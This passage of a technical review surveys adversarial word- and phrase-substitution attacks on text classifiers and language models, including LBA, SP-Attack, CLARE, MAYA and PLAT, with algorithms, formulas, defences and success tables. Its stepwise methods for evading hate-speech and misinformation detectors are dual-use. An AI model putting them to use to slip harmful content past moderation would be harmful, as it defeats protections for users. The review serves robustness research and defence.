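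| Attack | Film sentences | News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maheshwary and colleagues | 31.0% | 39.3% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| TextHoaxer | 21.6% | 25.4% | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| LeapAttack | 23.6% | 31.8% | 23.0% | 19.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 25.2% | 33.7% | 23.7% | 17.9% |
| LBA | 14.0% | 14.3% | 8.2% | 4.2% |
| Success rate, all five | 90.7% | 78.0% | 97.1% | 87.3% |

All five attacks fool BERT equally often because they share the random start, which alone decides whether an attack succeeds. LBA changes 35% to 70% fewer words than the next best attack, but its lead shrinks when many queries are allowed. With 150 queries per film sentence, LBA changed 12.1% of the words and HQA-Attack 14.4%, and their similarity scores were almost identical. Guo and colleagues did not test SSPAttack itself.

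TextFooler, which had access to the model's scores, succeeded on only 13.7% of film sentences and 40.3% of IMDB reviews under the same small query limits. It uses many of its queries to rank words, a step that a random start skips. The random start also has no minimum similarity requirement, so its higher success rate comes partly from changing the text more.

### What readers make of the results

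Guo and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o label the texts that LBA had altered to fool BERT. It gave the original label to 66.2% of the altered film sentences, whereas it labeled 91.5% of the unaltered ones correctly. On IMDB reviews, the figures were 91.9% for altered texts and 93.3% for unaltered ones.

Ten human volunteers, who saw texts made with a larger budget, gave the original label to only 70.4% of the altered film sentences, compared with 90.6% of the altered IMDB texts. So the attack probably changes the correct label of short texts quite often, rather than simply fooling GPT-4o as well. GPT-4o also rated just 38.0% of the altered film sentences and 15.5% of the altered news items as fully understandable.

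The paper's own examples include a restaurant review in which LBA changed "top notch and prompt" service to "top buttocks and expeditious". HQA-Attack's version of the same review has "topo furrows", so LBA's text may well be better, but a human reader would notice something wrong with both.

### Longer edits for language models

Guo and colleagues also attacked three instruction-following models, which classify text when prompted. These were Meta's Llama 2, Vicuna (derived from Llama) and a model referred to as GPT-4o. The paper lists the version of this last model as "GPT-4o-mini-tts", which is the name of a text-to-speech model, so it is unclear which model gave the answers.

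On Yelp reviews with 200 queries each, the results were:

| Victim model | Success rate | Words changed by LBA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.1% | 8.2% |
| Vicuna | 74.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 2 | 63.1% | 12.9% |
| "GPT-4o" | 50.7% | 22.3% |

The language models were harder to fool, so the attacks had to change more words. Changing 22.3% of an average Yelp review of 152 words means replacing about 34 of them. With neighbours of this quality, that tests how well a model handles garbled text more than how well it handles synonyms.

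### Asking the model how sure it is

An attacker can also get the missing score by asking an instruction-following model for it. In *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025), the attacker first asks the model for several guesses at the label, then asks how confident it is in each, from "lowest" to "highest". The attack converts these words to points from 1 to 5 and uses each label's share of the total as its score. It can then start from the original text and keep each synonym that lowers the score for the current label. It changes at most five words.

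Formento and colleagues tested this attack on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They report that it succeeded more often than SSPAttack, used fewer queries and kept the text more similar to the original.

How well this works depends on whether the model's stated confidence changes with the wording. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) deleted words from questions in order of importance. Average confidence moved erratically but stayed within 15% of its starting value, even with most of the words gone. The answers changed more often as more words were deleted, so they were a better indicator of the damage than stated confidence.

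They also built a version of TextFooler that ranks words by the model's stated confidence, and ran it on medical, general-knowledge and reasoning questions. Averaged over the question sets and four ways of asking for confidence, it changed 31% of the correct answers from Llama 3 8B and 13% of those from GPT-3.5. Some of these answers may have changed by chance, since one of the four ways samples several answers at random. The larger Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o were tested only with attacks that mix synonyms with other edits, such as typing errors or deleted words, so the study did not measure how synonyms alone affect them.

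### When the label is not on the list

A language model may also answer with a label it wasn't offered, such as "happy" when asked to choose between sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise. Other classifiers return several labels at once, and the number varies with the text. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) deals with both cases by grouping the answers.

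The attack queries the victim model on 50 texts, turns each text and its answer into a vector, and sorts the vectors into three clusters. The answers "joy" and "happy" should end up in the same cluster. The attack then trains a small stand-in model to predict the cluster from the text. The stand-in gives scores, so the attack can rank words in the usual way, by how much deleting each one raises the score of the cluster least like the text. It substitutes synonyms until the stand-in changes its answer or the similarity to the original falls to 0.94, and only then sends the text to the victim.

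The table compares this attack with the confidence attack of Formento and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues ran on the same models. In the second row, the attack sends five different texts and succeeds if any of them changes the answer.

| Attack | GPT-4o, emotions | GPT-4.1, emotions | GPT-4o, film reviews | GPT-4.1, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in, one query | 40.8% | 50.3% | 32.0% | 50.8% |
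| Stand-in, five queries | 63.7% | 75.2% | 56.1% | 80.7% |
| Stated confidence, 12 to 17 queries | 58.0% | 60.3% | 55.6% | 66.8% |

These rates are high for so few queries, but the standard of success is low. Any change in the model's answer counts as a success, and the film reviews have five labels, from "very negative" to "very positive". Replacing "awful" with a milder word could move a review from "very negative" to "negative", and the new label would be correct. Wang and colleagues checked meaning only with a similarity score. Their results for HQA-Attack and LeapAttack on GPT-4.1 are identical for the two collections, including the number of queries, which looks like a copying error.

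Rewording the input is a partial defence. When GPT-4o paraphrased each text before classification, the one-query success rate on emotions fell from 40.8% to 21.4% for GPT-4o and from 50.3% to 36.0% for GPT-4.1. A warning in the prompt about possible attacks helped less, lowering the rates to 34.0% and 45.6%.

### Which generations of models researchers have tested

Most of the evidence on label-only attacks still comes from BERT and older networks. The instruction-following models it covers are Llama 2 and Vicuna from 2023, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B, the Llama 3 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The newest of these, GPT-4.1, was released in April 2025. Wang and colleagues also list Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 as victims but report no success rates for them. Even LBA, published in 2026, was tested on models from 2023 and a version of GPT-4o. Much stronger models have come out since, so the success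 rates above are a poor guide to how often synonym substitution would fool them.

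## SP-Attack and changing only one word

LBA changes many words and then restores as many as it can. Xu and colleagues asked how often a single change would have been enough. Existing attacks often succeed by changing only one word, though they don't aim to. On film reviews, 66.6% of BAE's successful texts had only one changed word, as did 66.2% of those from CLARE, another attack built on a masked language model. On news items, the shares were 35.8% and 38.6%. The same words also recurred. Putting "online" into business stories, for example, repeatedly made a classifier label them technology news.

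Their single-change attack, SP-Attack, looks for such words in advance. Xu's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*, first proposed the idea as a way to save queries.

### Measuring what one word can do

The flip capability of a word w, written κ(w), is the share of sentences whose label the attacker can flip by putting w in place of one of their words:

κ(w) = (number of sentences that w can flip) / (number of sentences)

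The count includes only sentences that the classifier originally got right. A sentence counts as flipped if substituting w in at least one position changes the classifier's prediction.

The classifier's robustness, ρ, is the share of all word–sentence pairs in which no position works. It equals 1 minus the average κ over the vocabulary V:

ρ = 1 − (1/|V|) Σ κ(w)

In this invented example, a classifier has a vocabulary of four words, and the attack targets three news items. A 1 means that the word can change the classifier's label for the item.

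| Word | Business item | Sports item | World news item | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| online | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Linux | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| goal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the 12 pairs flip, so ρ is 8/12, or 67%.

Xu and colleagues measured both quantities exactly for BERT by trying every word in every position. BERT's ρ was 90.9% on news items and 83.8% on film reviews, so the average word could flip 9.1% of the news items and 16.2% of the reviews. For the strongest 0.1% of words, the figures were 38.7% and 49.4%.

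Even at a ρ of 90.9%, about 1,800 of the roughly 20,000 words considered can flip the classification of the average news item, and an attacker needs only one of them.

Neither measure takes meaning into account. If "never" turns praise into a complaint and the classifier changes its answer, κ counts this as a flip, even though the new answer is correct. A good sentiment classifier should therefore have a ρ below 100%.

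The figure of 49.4% is a share of sentences, not of reversals. Chandler (2025), in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, an MIT News article, reports instead that 0.1% of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all the reversals. Even if each of those words flipped every film review, together they would account for only 0.1/16.2, or 0.6%, of the reversals.

### Finding the strong words

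Trying 20,000 words in every position of a 43-word news item means classifying 860,000 texts. The exact measurement took 197 hours on one graphics card for news and 115 hours for film reviews. Xu and colleagues therefore also built a faster method, which estimates the effect of each swap and tests only the promising ones:

1. Hide each word of the sentence in turn behind a mask and run the classifier forwards and backwards once. This gives the probability of the correct label y for the masked sentence sₖ, and the gradient at the mask.
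2. Estimate the log probability of y with word w in position k:

   u = log f(y | sₖ) + ∇ · (e_w − e_mask)

Here ∇ is the gradient, and e_w and e_mask are the vectors of the word and the mask.
3. Test the swaps on the classifier, starting with the lowest u, and stop after 512 failures in a row.
4. Test the words that have flipped the most other sentences with the same label, each in its most promising position. Stop again after 512 failures in a row.

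In a made-up example, the classifier gives "business" a log probability of −0.1 (about 90%) when one word is masked, and the product of the gradient and the vector difference for "online" is −1.5. Adding the two gives an estimated log probability of −1.6 (about 20%), so "online" ranks near the top of the candidates to try. The second step needs no further runs of the classifier, because it only multiplies vectors.

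The method can miss flips but never counts false ones, so it never underestimates ρ. It estimated ρ at 91.5% for news and 86.4% for film reviews, close to the exact values.

Computing the gradients requires white-box access. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could compute κ and leak the strongest words to people who can only send texts to the classifier.

On film reviews, SP-Attack's preparation takes 12,242 queries per sentence examined. Each attack then takes 470 queries, compared with 1,460 for CLARE. If the attacker examines 1,000 sentences, SP-Attack uses fewer queries in total than CLARE only after about 12,400 attacks. TextFooler needed 166 queries per film sentence in its own paper, with no preparation.

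### From strong words to a finished text

SP-Attack takes the 50 words with the highest κ and considers each one as a replacement at every position, so a 32-word review gives 1,600 possible texts. The attack tests these texts in random order until 50 have flipped the label or none are left. Much of its query count comes from continuing after the first success, which is where TextFooler stops.

It then picks the flipped text x′ with the highest score:

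3 × cos(H(x′), H(x)) − 20 × PPL(x′)/PPL(x)

H is the sentence vector from the Universal Sentence Encoder. PPL is the text's perplexity under the language model BERT, which is lower when BERT assigns the words higher probability. Fluent texts usually have low perplexity.

With these weights, the choice depends almost entirely on fluency. Raising the similarity from 0.8 to 1 adds 0.6 to the score, and a 3% rise in perplexity relative to the original subtracts the same amount.

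### One change against many

The main comparison covers eight experiments with four collections of texts and two classifiers, BERT and DistilBERT. The collections are news items (AG), two sets of film-review sentences (MR and SST2) and a hate-speech detection set. In each experiment the researchers attacked 1,000 test sentences and counted an attack as successful only if the sentence similarity was above 0.8.

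The table, from Xu and colleagues, gives attack success rates in per cent. Where a cell has two figures, the second counts only attacks that succeeded by changing one word.

| Victim and texts | TextFooler | BAE | CLARE | SP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG | 65.2 / 11.1 | 19.3 / 6.9 | 84.4 / 32.6 | 82.7 |
| BERT, MR | 72.4 / 35.6 | 41.3 / 27.5 | 90.0 / 59.6 | 93.5 |
| BERT, SST2 | 63.6 / 28.8 | 42.8 / 29.4 | 87.5 / 57.6 | 82.1 |
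| BERT, hate speech | 57.2 / 33.9 | 37.9 / 31.1 | 83.6 / 49.0 | 92.1 |
| DistilBERT, AG | 73.1 / 13.4 | 21.6 / 7.9 | 88.1 / 30.3 | 89.9 |
| DistilBERT, MR | 70.4 / 35.5 | 44.8 / 31.4 | 89.8 / 63.9 | 73.2 |
| DistilBERT, SST2 | 68.9 / 32.1 | 45.4 / 30.0 | 88.2 / 59.6 | 85.1 |
| DistilBERT, hate speech | 59.8 / 33.7 | 37.5 / 29.6 | 85.9 / 48.1 | 94.2 |

SP-Attack succeeded at least 73% of the time in every experiment and more than 80% in seven of the eight. It beat CLARE, the best of the attacks that may change many words, in four experiments. Their average success rates are almost the same, 86.6% for SP-Attack and 87.2% for CLARE.

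TextFooler's success rate falls by 38.3 percentage points on average when only one-word changes count. This drop overstates how much it depends on changing several words, because the researchers seem to have picked the one-word changes out of its finished texts rather than rerun it with a limit of one change. On AG, its one-word success rate of 11.1% is exactly what you get by counting only the 17.0% of its successes that changed one word. TextFooler builds each swap on the ones before it, so it never checks whether the second swap would have been enough alone.

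The result is weaker on RoBERTa. SP-Attack succeeded on 78.7% of the AG texts, 85.9% of MR, 68.1% of SST2 and 86.1% of the hate-speech texts, and beat CLARE only on hate speech. RoBERTa dates from 2019, and Xu and colleagues left large language models to future work.

### The changed word need not be a synonym

SP-Attack does so well with one change because it can use words that a synonym attack would not try. When Yang and colleagues tried every one-word swap with five candidates per word, they fooled BERT on only 20% of film-review sentences. SP-Attack uses the same 50 words for every sentence, selected for their effect on the classifier.

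On AG, seven of the ten strongest words relate to technology. "Linux" alone can flip 49% of the items. A sports story does not become technology news because it contains the word "Linux", so the classifier probably relies on the word too heavily. Removing the strongest words from items that contained them barely lowered its accuracy.

On MR, most of the ten strongest words are negative, such as "never". These are more troublesome, since turning "I always enjoy his films" into "I never enjoy his films" changes the correct label.

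The similarity check probably accepts many such swaps, because it uses the encoder that Chiang and Lee found could not distinguish good replacements from bad ones. Xu and colleagues also compared the attacks on AG and MR under a range of similarity and perplexity limits. SP-Attack did at least as well as the others at equal limits, but this shows only that its texts are no worse by these measures.

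The human ratings are more informative. The researchers took 100 texts from each of the two collections, using only texts that TextFooler, CLARE and SP-Attack had all attacked successfully. Two workers rated each altered text from 1 to 5 for similarity to the original and for fluency, and judged whether the original label still applied.

| Texts and attack | Similarity | Fluency | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
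| AG, TextFooler | 3.40 | 3.41 | 80% |
| AG, CLARE | 3.37 | 3.33 | 82% |
| AG, SP-Attack | 3.47 | 3.39 | 87% |
| MR, TextFooler | 3.93 | 3.47 | 69% |
| MR, CLARE | 3.96 | 3.41 | 83% |
| MR, SP-Attack | 4.02 | 3.48 | 93% |

SP-Attack kept the label most often. Each percentage is based on 200 judgements, so its five-point lead on AG could be chance, but its ten-point lead on MR probably isn't. Its 93% is surprisingly high for an attack that relies on words like "never". Choosing the most fluent of up to 50 flipped texts may help, and some flips come from positions where the word barely changes the meaning.

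SP-Attack's similarity scores are less impressive. It leads by less than 0.1, even though changing only one word should give it a clear advantage over attacks that change several. Its one substitution presumably distorts the meaning more than each of theirs does. The fluency ratings on AG are almost uninformative, because the two workers differed by an average of 1.59 points, and two people picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would differ by an average of 1.6.

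One-word changes fared much worse against misinformation detectors. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) extends a beam-search attack that takes its replacement words from RoBERTa. The attack can also delete words. About 36% of its 6,503 successful texts changed only one word, although the paper calls this the majority. As with SP-Attack, the same strong words recurred, with "facts" appearing in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488.

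Human raters judged that only 7% of a sample of its texts kept their meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. In one, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". The texts all came from a fact-checking task, where changing one word can easily produce a different claim, and nearly all of them targeted a model trained to resist attacks. Some had many changes, so the 7% doesn't measure the effect of single changes alone.

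### One word in a search engine

Single-word changes also work on models that rank search results. Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, tried to move a document up the ranking by adding one word that represents the query. They find this word by averaging the counter-fitted vectors of the query's words and choosing the word whose vector is nearest to the average.

Against a BERT-based ranker, their best version raised 91.0% of documents in one set of queries, by an average of 13 places. PRADA, an attack that replaces many words, raised 96.7% by an average of 18 places but changed about eight times as much of the text. Both attacks used gradients, and any rise in rank counted as a success.

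That version inserts the word instead of replacing one. Another version replaces the document's most similar word with the query word, which is closer to synonym substitution. It raised only 38.1% of documents, but it also picks the position without gradients, so the difference in results is not due only to the kind of edit.

### Training against single changes

Xu and colleagues also built a defence, SP-Defense, which continues training the classifier on texts with one changed word. In each batch, half the texts receive the one-word swap estimated from gradients to do the most harm. The other half are a random mix of unaltered texts, texts with one random swap, and texts with one word swapped for a word that is much more frequent under a different label. All texts keep their original labels.

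The table gives the results for BERT in per cent, before and after this training.

| Texts | Accuracy | ρ, training sentences | ρ, test sentences | SP-Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG | 93.7 / 94.3 | 91.5 / 97.4 | 90.1 / 94.1 | 82.7 / 33.7 |
| MR | 87.7 / 87.5 | 86.4 / 99.8 | 77.2 / 83.1 | 93.5 / 61.8 |
| SST2 | 80.6 / 79.3 | 74.7 / 90.0 | 76.6 / 80.5 | 82.1 / 68.8 |
| Hate speech | 94.5 / 93.7 | 72.6 / 96.6 | 71.4 / 92.5 | 92.1 / 64.4 |

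The defence raised ρ by an average of 14.6 points on training sentences and 8.7 points on test sentences, with little loss of accuracy. The gap is widest on MR, where ρ reached 99.8% on training sentences and 83.1% on test sentences. BERT had probably memorized the labels of its training reviews, regardless of which word the defence put into them. Some of those labels must also have been wrong after a swap, since a random or harmful swap can reverse a review's sentiment.

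SP-Attack still succeeded on more than 60% of the texts in three of the four collections. On DistilBERT, the defence lowered its success rate by an average of 21.2 percentage points but did not lower it on MR (73.2% before and 73.4% after).

SP-Defense helped less against attacks that can change several words. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 72.4% to 60.1% on MR but only from 63.6% to 62.8% on SST2, and CLARE still succeeded at least 75% of the time on every dataset. Training with A2T's synonym swaps gave broadly similar protection against TextFooler, but on AG it took 15 hours, against 1.4 hours for SP-Defense.

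## Replacing phrases instead of single words

"High school" is a fixed phrase, so replacing "high" with its synonym "tall" gives "tall school" and loses the phrase's meaning. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks*, along with "Fresh York" for "New York" and "Major School" for "Primary School". Candidates from a recent language model can have the same problem. In *JevAdvBench*, an attack turned "How many disposable virtual cards" into "In what manner many disposable virtual cards", although "how" doesn't mean "in what manner" when it comes before "many".

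Agreement causes a similar problem, since replacing "good" with "excellent" in "a good film" also requires changing "a" to "an". An attack that replaces the whole phrase avoids this.

Of the four attacks below, the first replaces pairs of words that have a dictionary entry, and the last can refill almost any phrase.

### Two-word synonyms from a dictionary

Yang and colleagues call their attack BU-SPO. It uses WordNet, which has entries for many fixed phrases as well as single words.

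1. Join each word to the next one and look up the pair in WordNet. If the pair has synonyms, these become its candidates, and the attack no longer considers replacing the two words separately.
2. For all other words, collect single-word candidates from both WordNet and HowNet, keeping only those with the same part of speech.
3. Try every candidate on the victim model and keep the best one for each position.
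4. Make the single replacement that lowers the model's score most. Then try adding each of the others to it, keep the best combination, and repeat until the label flips or the text has 20 replacements.

The last step of BU-SPO, an "adaptive order", checks the first word combined with the second and the first combined with the third. An attack that ranks the words only once always adds the second word before the third, even if replacing the first and third would have been enough.

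Some of BU-SPO's replacements are very good. In a film review, it changed "a bit too much peroxide" to "a little too much peroxide", which lowered a convolutional network's score for the correct label from 70.5% to 1.9%. In a news item, it changed "information technology company" to "IT company", whereas PWWS produced "entropy technology company".

However, a phrase can also have several senses. The attack changed "New York" at the head of a news report from the city to "Empire State", a nickname for the state. Yang and colleagues also list "data mining" as a good replacement for "machine learning", although these are different fields.

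They ran the same search with three sources of candidates to measure what the pairs contribute. Each cell gives the attack success rate and the average number of replacements.

| Victim and texts | WordNet, single words | HowNet added | Two-word units added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | 95.6%, 4.5 | 100%, 2.1 | 100%, 2.1 |
| LSTM, news | 81.1%, 6.0 | 88.4%, 5.7 | 86.2%, 6.0 |
| CNN, Yahoo questions | 70.3%, 2.8 | 90.1%, 1.9 | 88.6%, 1.9 |

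The whole gain in success rate comes from HowNet. Adding two-word units lowered the success rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and texts and never raised it, probably because when a pair has even one dictionary synonym, the attack can't use any single-word candidates for either word. Similarity to the original text rose by less than 0.005. The two-word units may make the text easier to read, but the paper has no human ratings to confirm this.

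### Adding a word or merging two

CLARE, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, needs no dictionary of phrases. It hides part of the text behind a mask and has a masked language model, a small version of RoBERTa, fill the gap with one word. It can do this in three ways:

- *Replace* hides one word, so "fantastic" can become "amazing".
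- *Insert* adds a mask between two words, so "I recommend" can become "I highly recommend".
- *Merge* hides two neighbouring words behind a single mask, so "cybersecurity chief" can become "consultant".

CLARE keeps a filling only if the language model gives it a high enough probability and the Universal Sentence Encoder gives the new text a high enough similarity to the original. Of these, it picks the one that lowers the victim's score most. It scores the three edits at every position of the original text, keeps the best one for each position, and applies these in order of their scores until the label flips. Unlike BU-SPO, it doesn't update the order after each edit.

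CLARE can therefore change the length of a text, but each edit puts in only one word, so it can't turn "vomit" into "throw up" with one edit. A merge could turn "throw up" into "vomit", but CLARE merges only noun phrases because the researchers found that this gave more grammatical results.

They tested each edit separately on BERT with news items:

| Edits allowed | Success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
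| Merge only | 47.2% | 6.2% |
| Replace only | 66.7% | 7.7% |
| Insert only | 68.1% | 7.2% |
| All three | 79.1% | 6.1% |

Insertion, the most successful edit, adds information, so it is not synonym substitution. In one sentence pair, "nothing happened" became "nothing unexpected happened". In a restaurant review, CLARE inserted "bland" into a sentence praising a soup's flavour, producing "doesn't just taste bland like hot water".

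Human judges compared CLARE's versions of 300 news items with TextFooler's. In 56.1% of their answers they chose CLARE's version as closer in meaning to the original, and in 15.8% they chose TextFooler's. The judges gave the correct label to 68.0% of CLARE's texts, 70.1% of TextFooler's and 71% of the unaltered ones, so CLARE seems to have changed the correct label of few texts on this task.

### Paraphrasing a phrase on its own

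Phrases inside a sentence are nested. "The Wolf Pack" is a phrase, and so is the longer "welcome the Wolf Pack to Allen Fieldhouse" that contains it. A parser can find all these units, called constituents. In *Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning*, Chen, Su and Wei (2021) use them as the units of an attack named MAYA:

1. Paraphrase every constituent of two or more words, and the sentence as a whole, with three programs. One of them translates the text into another language and back. Discard any result in which LanguageTool finds more errors than in the original.
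2. Make further versions of the sentence in which one word is masked.
3. Query the victim with all these versions. If any paraphrase flips the label, return the one most similar to the original.
4. Otherwise, keep the version that lowers the score most and start again from there. If that version has a masked word, first try ten fillings from BERT and check that the best of them still beats the best paraphrase.

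In a basketball story, MAYA changed "when they welcome the Wolf Pack to Allen Fieldhouse" to "when the Wolf Pack is welcomed to the semifinals". A word-for-word attack could not have produced this paraphrase. The verb agrees with the new subject, but the paraphrase also replaced the name of an arena with a stage of a tournament.

The table gives the success rate against BERT and the average number of queries per successful attack.

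| Attack | Film sentences | News |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.4%, 99 | 88.7%, 216 |
| BERT-Attack | 90.4%, 81 | 81.3%, 181 |
| MAYA | 98.8%, 71 | 93.1%, 203 |
| MAYA with a learned choice | 94.4%, 18 | 81.0%, 42 |

MAYA needs about as many queries as the word-level attacks because paraphrasing programs generate its replacement phrases and supply only a few versions of each. When Chen and colleagues allowed MAYA to change only phrases, it succeeded on 51.9% of the film sentences, using 26 queries. Replacing only single words, as BERT-Attack does, succeeded far more often, and combining the two methods succeeded most often.

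The learned version in the last row replaces most of the queries with a prediction. A BERT model predicts which version of a sentence MAYA would choose, so the attack queries the victim only about that one. The researchers trained this model on a local copy of the victim, and the table does not count the queries to that copy. The learned version also works when the victim returns only labels. In that setting, it succeeded 94.9% of the time on film sentences with 22 queries, while the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues, which starts from a random set of changes, succeeded 81.8% of the time with 7,461.

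MAYA's texts were also more likely to fool a second model. Of those that fooled BERT on film sentences, 43.5% also fooled RoBERTa, compared with 20.8% for TextFooler. The paraphrases may expose a weakness that both models share, or MAYA may have changed the correct label more often than TextFooler did. A text whose correct label has changed will seem to fool any good model.

The method's main weakness is that the paraphrasing programs process only the phrase, without the sentence around it. One restaurant review said that the quality of the food "has really plummeted over the past year". MAYA changed this to "has really last year was a big one for the fall".

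### Refilling a phrase from its context

PLAT avoids this fault by showing a language model the rest of the text. Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*. It works as follows:

1. *Find the phrases.* A parser breaks the text into noun phrases, verb phrases, prepositional phrases and so on. PLAT keeps those whose part of the parse tree is at most four levels deep, which rules out very long ones.
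2. *Rank them.* PLAT masks every word of a phrase a and measures how far the victim's probability for the correct label y falls: I(a) = P(y | x) − P(y | x with a masked).
3. *Refill the most important phrase.* PLAT replaces the whole phrase with one blank. BART, a language model that can fill a blank with several words, samples 5,000 fillings. A filling may be shorter than the original phrase or up to three tokens longer (a token is a word or part of one).
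4. *Filter by label.* PLAT discards fillings that fit another label better than the correct one.
5. *Choose.* PLAT queries the victim with each remaining filling and keeps the one that lowers the probability of the correct label most.
6. *Stop or continue.* If the label has flipped, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise PLAT moves on to the next most important phrase that doesn't overlap with one it has changed. It does the same if no filling passed the filter. It gives up after 11 rounds.

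The label filter in the fourth step is the main novelty. It uses a version of RoBERTa that the researchers trained further on the labelled texts of the task, with a marker for the label in front of each text. This model can estimate how likely a word is in, say, a negative review. For a filling b made up of the tokens z₁ to z_m, PLAT masks one token at a time and multiplies the probabilities:

L(b, y) = P(z₁ | rest, y) × P(z₂ | rest, y) × … × P(z_m | rest, y)

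It then compares the correct label with the best of the others:

R = L(b, y) / max L(b, y′), over all labels y′ other than y

A filling passes if R is at least 1. Suppose the attack is refilling "really plummeted" in a negative review (the probabilities are invented):

| Filling | L, negative | L, positive | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| somewhat plummeted | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.0008 | 6.25 | passes |
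| really improved | 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004 | 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 | 0.2 | fails |

In the review about the food, PLAT changed "really plummeted" to "also somewhat plummeted", while CLARE changed "plummeted" to "soared", which reverses the complaint. A similarity threshold might have accepted both edits, since sentence encoders tend to give opposites high similarity scores.

PLAT's filter checks only the label, and no other step tests whether the meaning is preserved. BART doesn't receive the phrase it replaces. In one review, PLAT changed the opening "I love this place" to "I can't recommend Aptopia enough", which is grammatical and still positive, but "Aptopia" is made up.

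The evidence for the filter is indirect. Lei and colleagues trained classifiers only on altered Yelp reviews, reasoning that wrong labels in the training data would lower accuracy on ordinary reviews. Accuracy was 88.8% with the filter and 87.3% without it, a small difference in the filter's favour. The filter also needs plenty of labelled text, which an attacker may not have.

### What a phrase costs to search

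A run of m neighbouring words can start at W − m + 1 places in a text of W words. If each word in the run has T candidates and any choice can go with any other, there are T^m ways to fill it. For a sentence of 20 words with 50 candidates each:

| Unit replaced | Places | Ways to fill it | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Two neighbouring words | 19 | 2,500 | 47,500 |
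| Three neighbouring words | 18 | 125,000 | 2,250,000 |

Trying every pair once would cost about $24 to $48 at Li and Yang's estimate of $0.50 to $1 per 1,000 queries. Nearly all the pairs would be nonsense, because two words chosen separately rarely form a phrase. The table also leaves out replacements of a different length, such as "IT" for "information technology".

The four attacks limit the number of possible replacements in different ways. A dictionary supplies only a few synonyms for each phrase, and none for most pairs of neighbouring words. CLARE chooses only one new word to replace two old ones. MAYA takes a few paraphrases from each program.

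PLAT's sampling takes the most computation. It draws 5,000 fillings for one phrase, twice the 2,500 combinations possible when two words are replaced independently from 50 candidates each. Lei and colleagues varied the sample size on Yelp reviews. Edit distance in this table is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the text.

| Fillings sampled per phrase | Success | Edit distance |
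|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.8% | 0.28 |
| 100 | 92.2% | 0.28 |
| 500 | 97.6% | 0.22 |
| 5,000 | 98.4% | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 98.5% | 0.16 |

The attack's success rate levels off at about 500 samples. Increasing the number from 500 to 5,000 adds less than one percentage point but shrinks the edits by almost a quarter. A larger sample is presumably more likely to contain a filling that flips the label by itself, so the attack needs to change fewer phrases. An attacker who only wants to fool the model could use 500 samples instead of 5,000.

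The depth limit matters more than Lei and colleagues suggest when they call its effect on success slight. The effect is slight from four levels upwards, but with a limit of two levels, success falls to 27.4%.

No common measure of cost exists for the four attacks, but their papers and one later comparison allow a rough picture:

| Attack | Queries | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| BU-SPO | at most 1,210 for 20 words with 50 candidates each | not reported |
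| CLARE | 1,460 on film reviews | 7 seconds on news |
| MAYA | 71 on film sentences, 203 on news | not reported |
| PLAT | up to 5,000 per phrase | 96 seconds on Yelp |

BU-SPO's algorithm makes at most 1,210 queries, of which 20 × 50 = 1,000 find the best candidate for each position and up to 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 combine them. This is close to the limit for ranked greedy search (1,020) and far below the one for plain greedy search (10,500), because BU-SPO never retests the candidates it has rejected. CLARE's query count comes from Xu and colleagues, who measured it for comparison with SP-Attack.

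PLAT's figure is also an upper limit, because some of the 5,000 fillings will be duplicates and the label filter removes others before they reach the victim model. Still, 11 phrases could take up to 55,000 queries, so PLAT suits researchers testing their own model far better than an attacker who pays for each query. CLARE and PLAT ran on the same type of graphics card, but the Yelp reviews are almost three times as long as the news items, which explains part of the difference in time.

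### Large gains on news, small ones on reviews

Lei and colleagues ran PLAT and four other attacks on BERT, using 1,000 texts from each collection. One of the four, StyleAdv, rewrites the whole text in another style, such as that of tweets, poetry or the Bible. They used GPT-2 to measure perplexity (lower is more fluent). The unaltered texts scored 51.5 on Yelp and 62.8 on news.

| Texts and attack | Success | Edit distance | Perplexity | New grammar errors |
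|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, TextFooler | 94.5% | 0.11 | 101.1 | 0.73 |
| Yelp, CLARE | 97.3% | 0.07 | 65.2 | 0.08 |
| Yelp, MAYA | 97.0% | 0.43 | 78.9 | 5.23 |
| Yelp, StyleAdv | 90.1% | 0.96 | 132.0 | −0.64 |
| Yelp, PLAT | 98.4% | 0.17 | 56.8 | 0.33 |
| News, TextFooler | 65.5% | 0.29 | 339.0 | 1.43 |
| News, CLARE | 68.0% | 0.09 | 97.2 | −0.03 |
| News, MAYA | 94.2% | 0.64 | 168.6 | 4.30 |
| News, StyleAdv | 79.6% | 0.97 | 111.3 | −0.31 |
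| News, PLAT | 95.7% | 0.34 | 80.3 | 0.58 |

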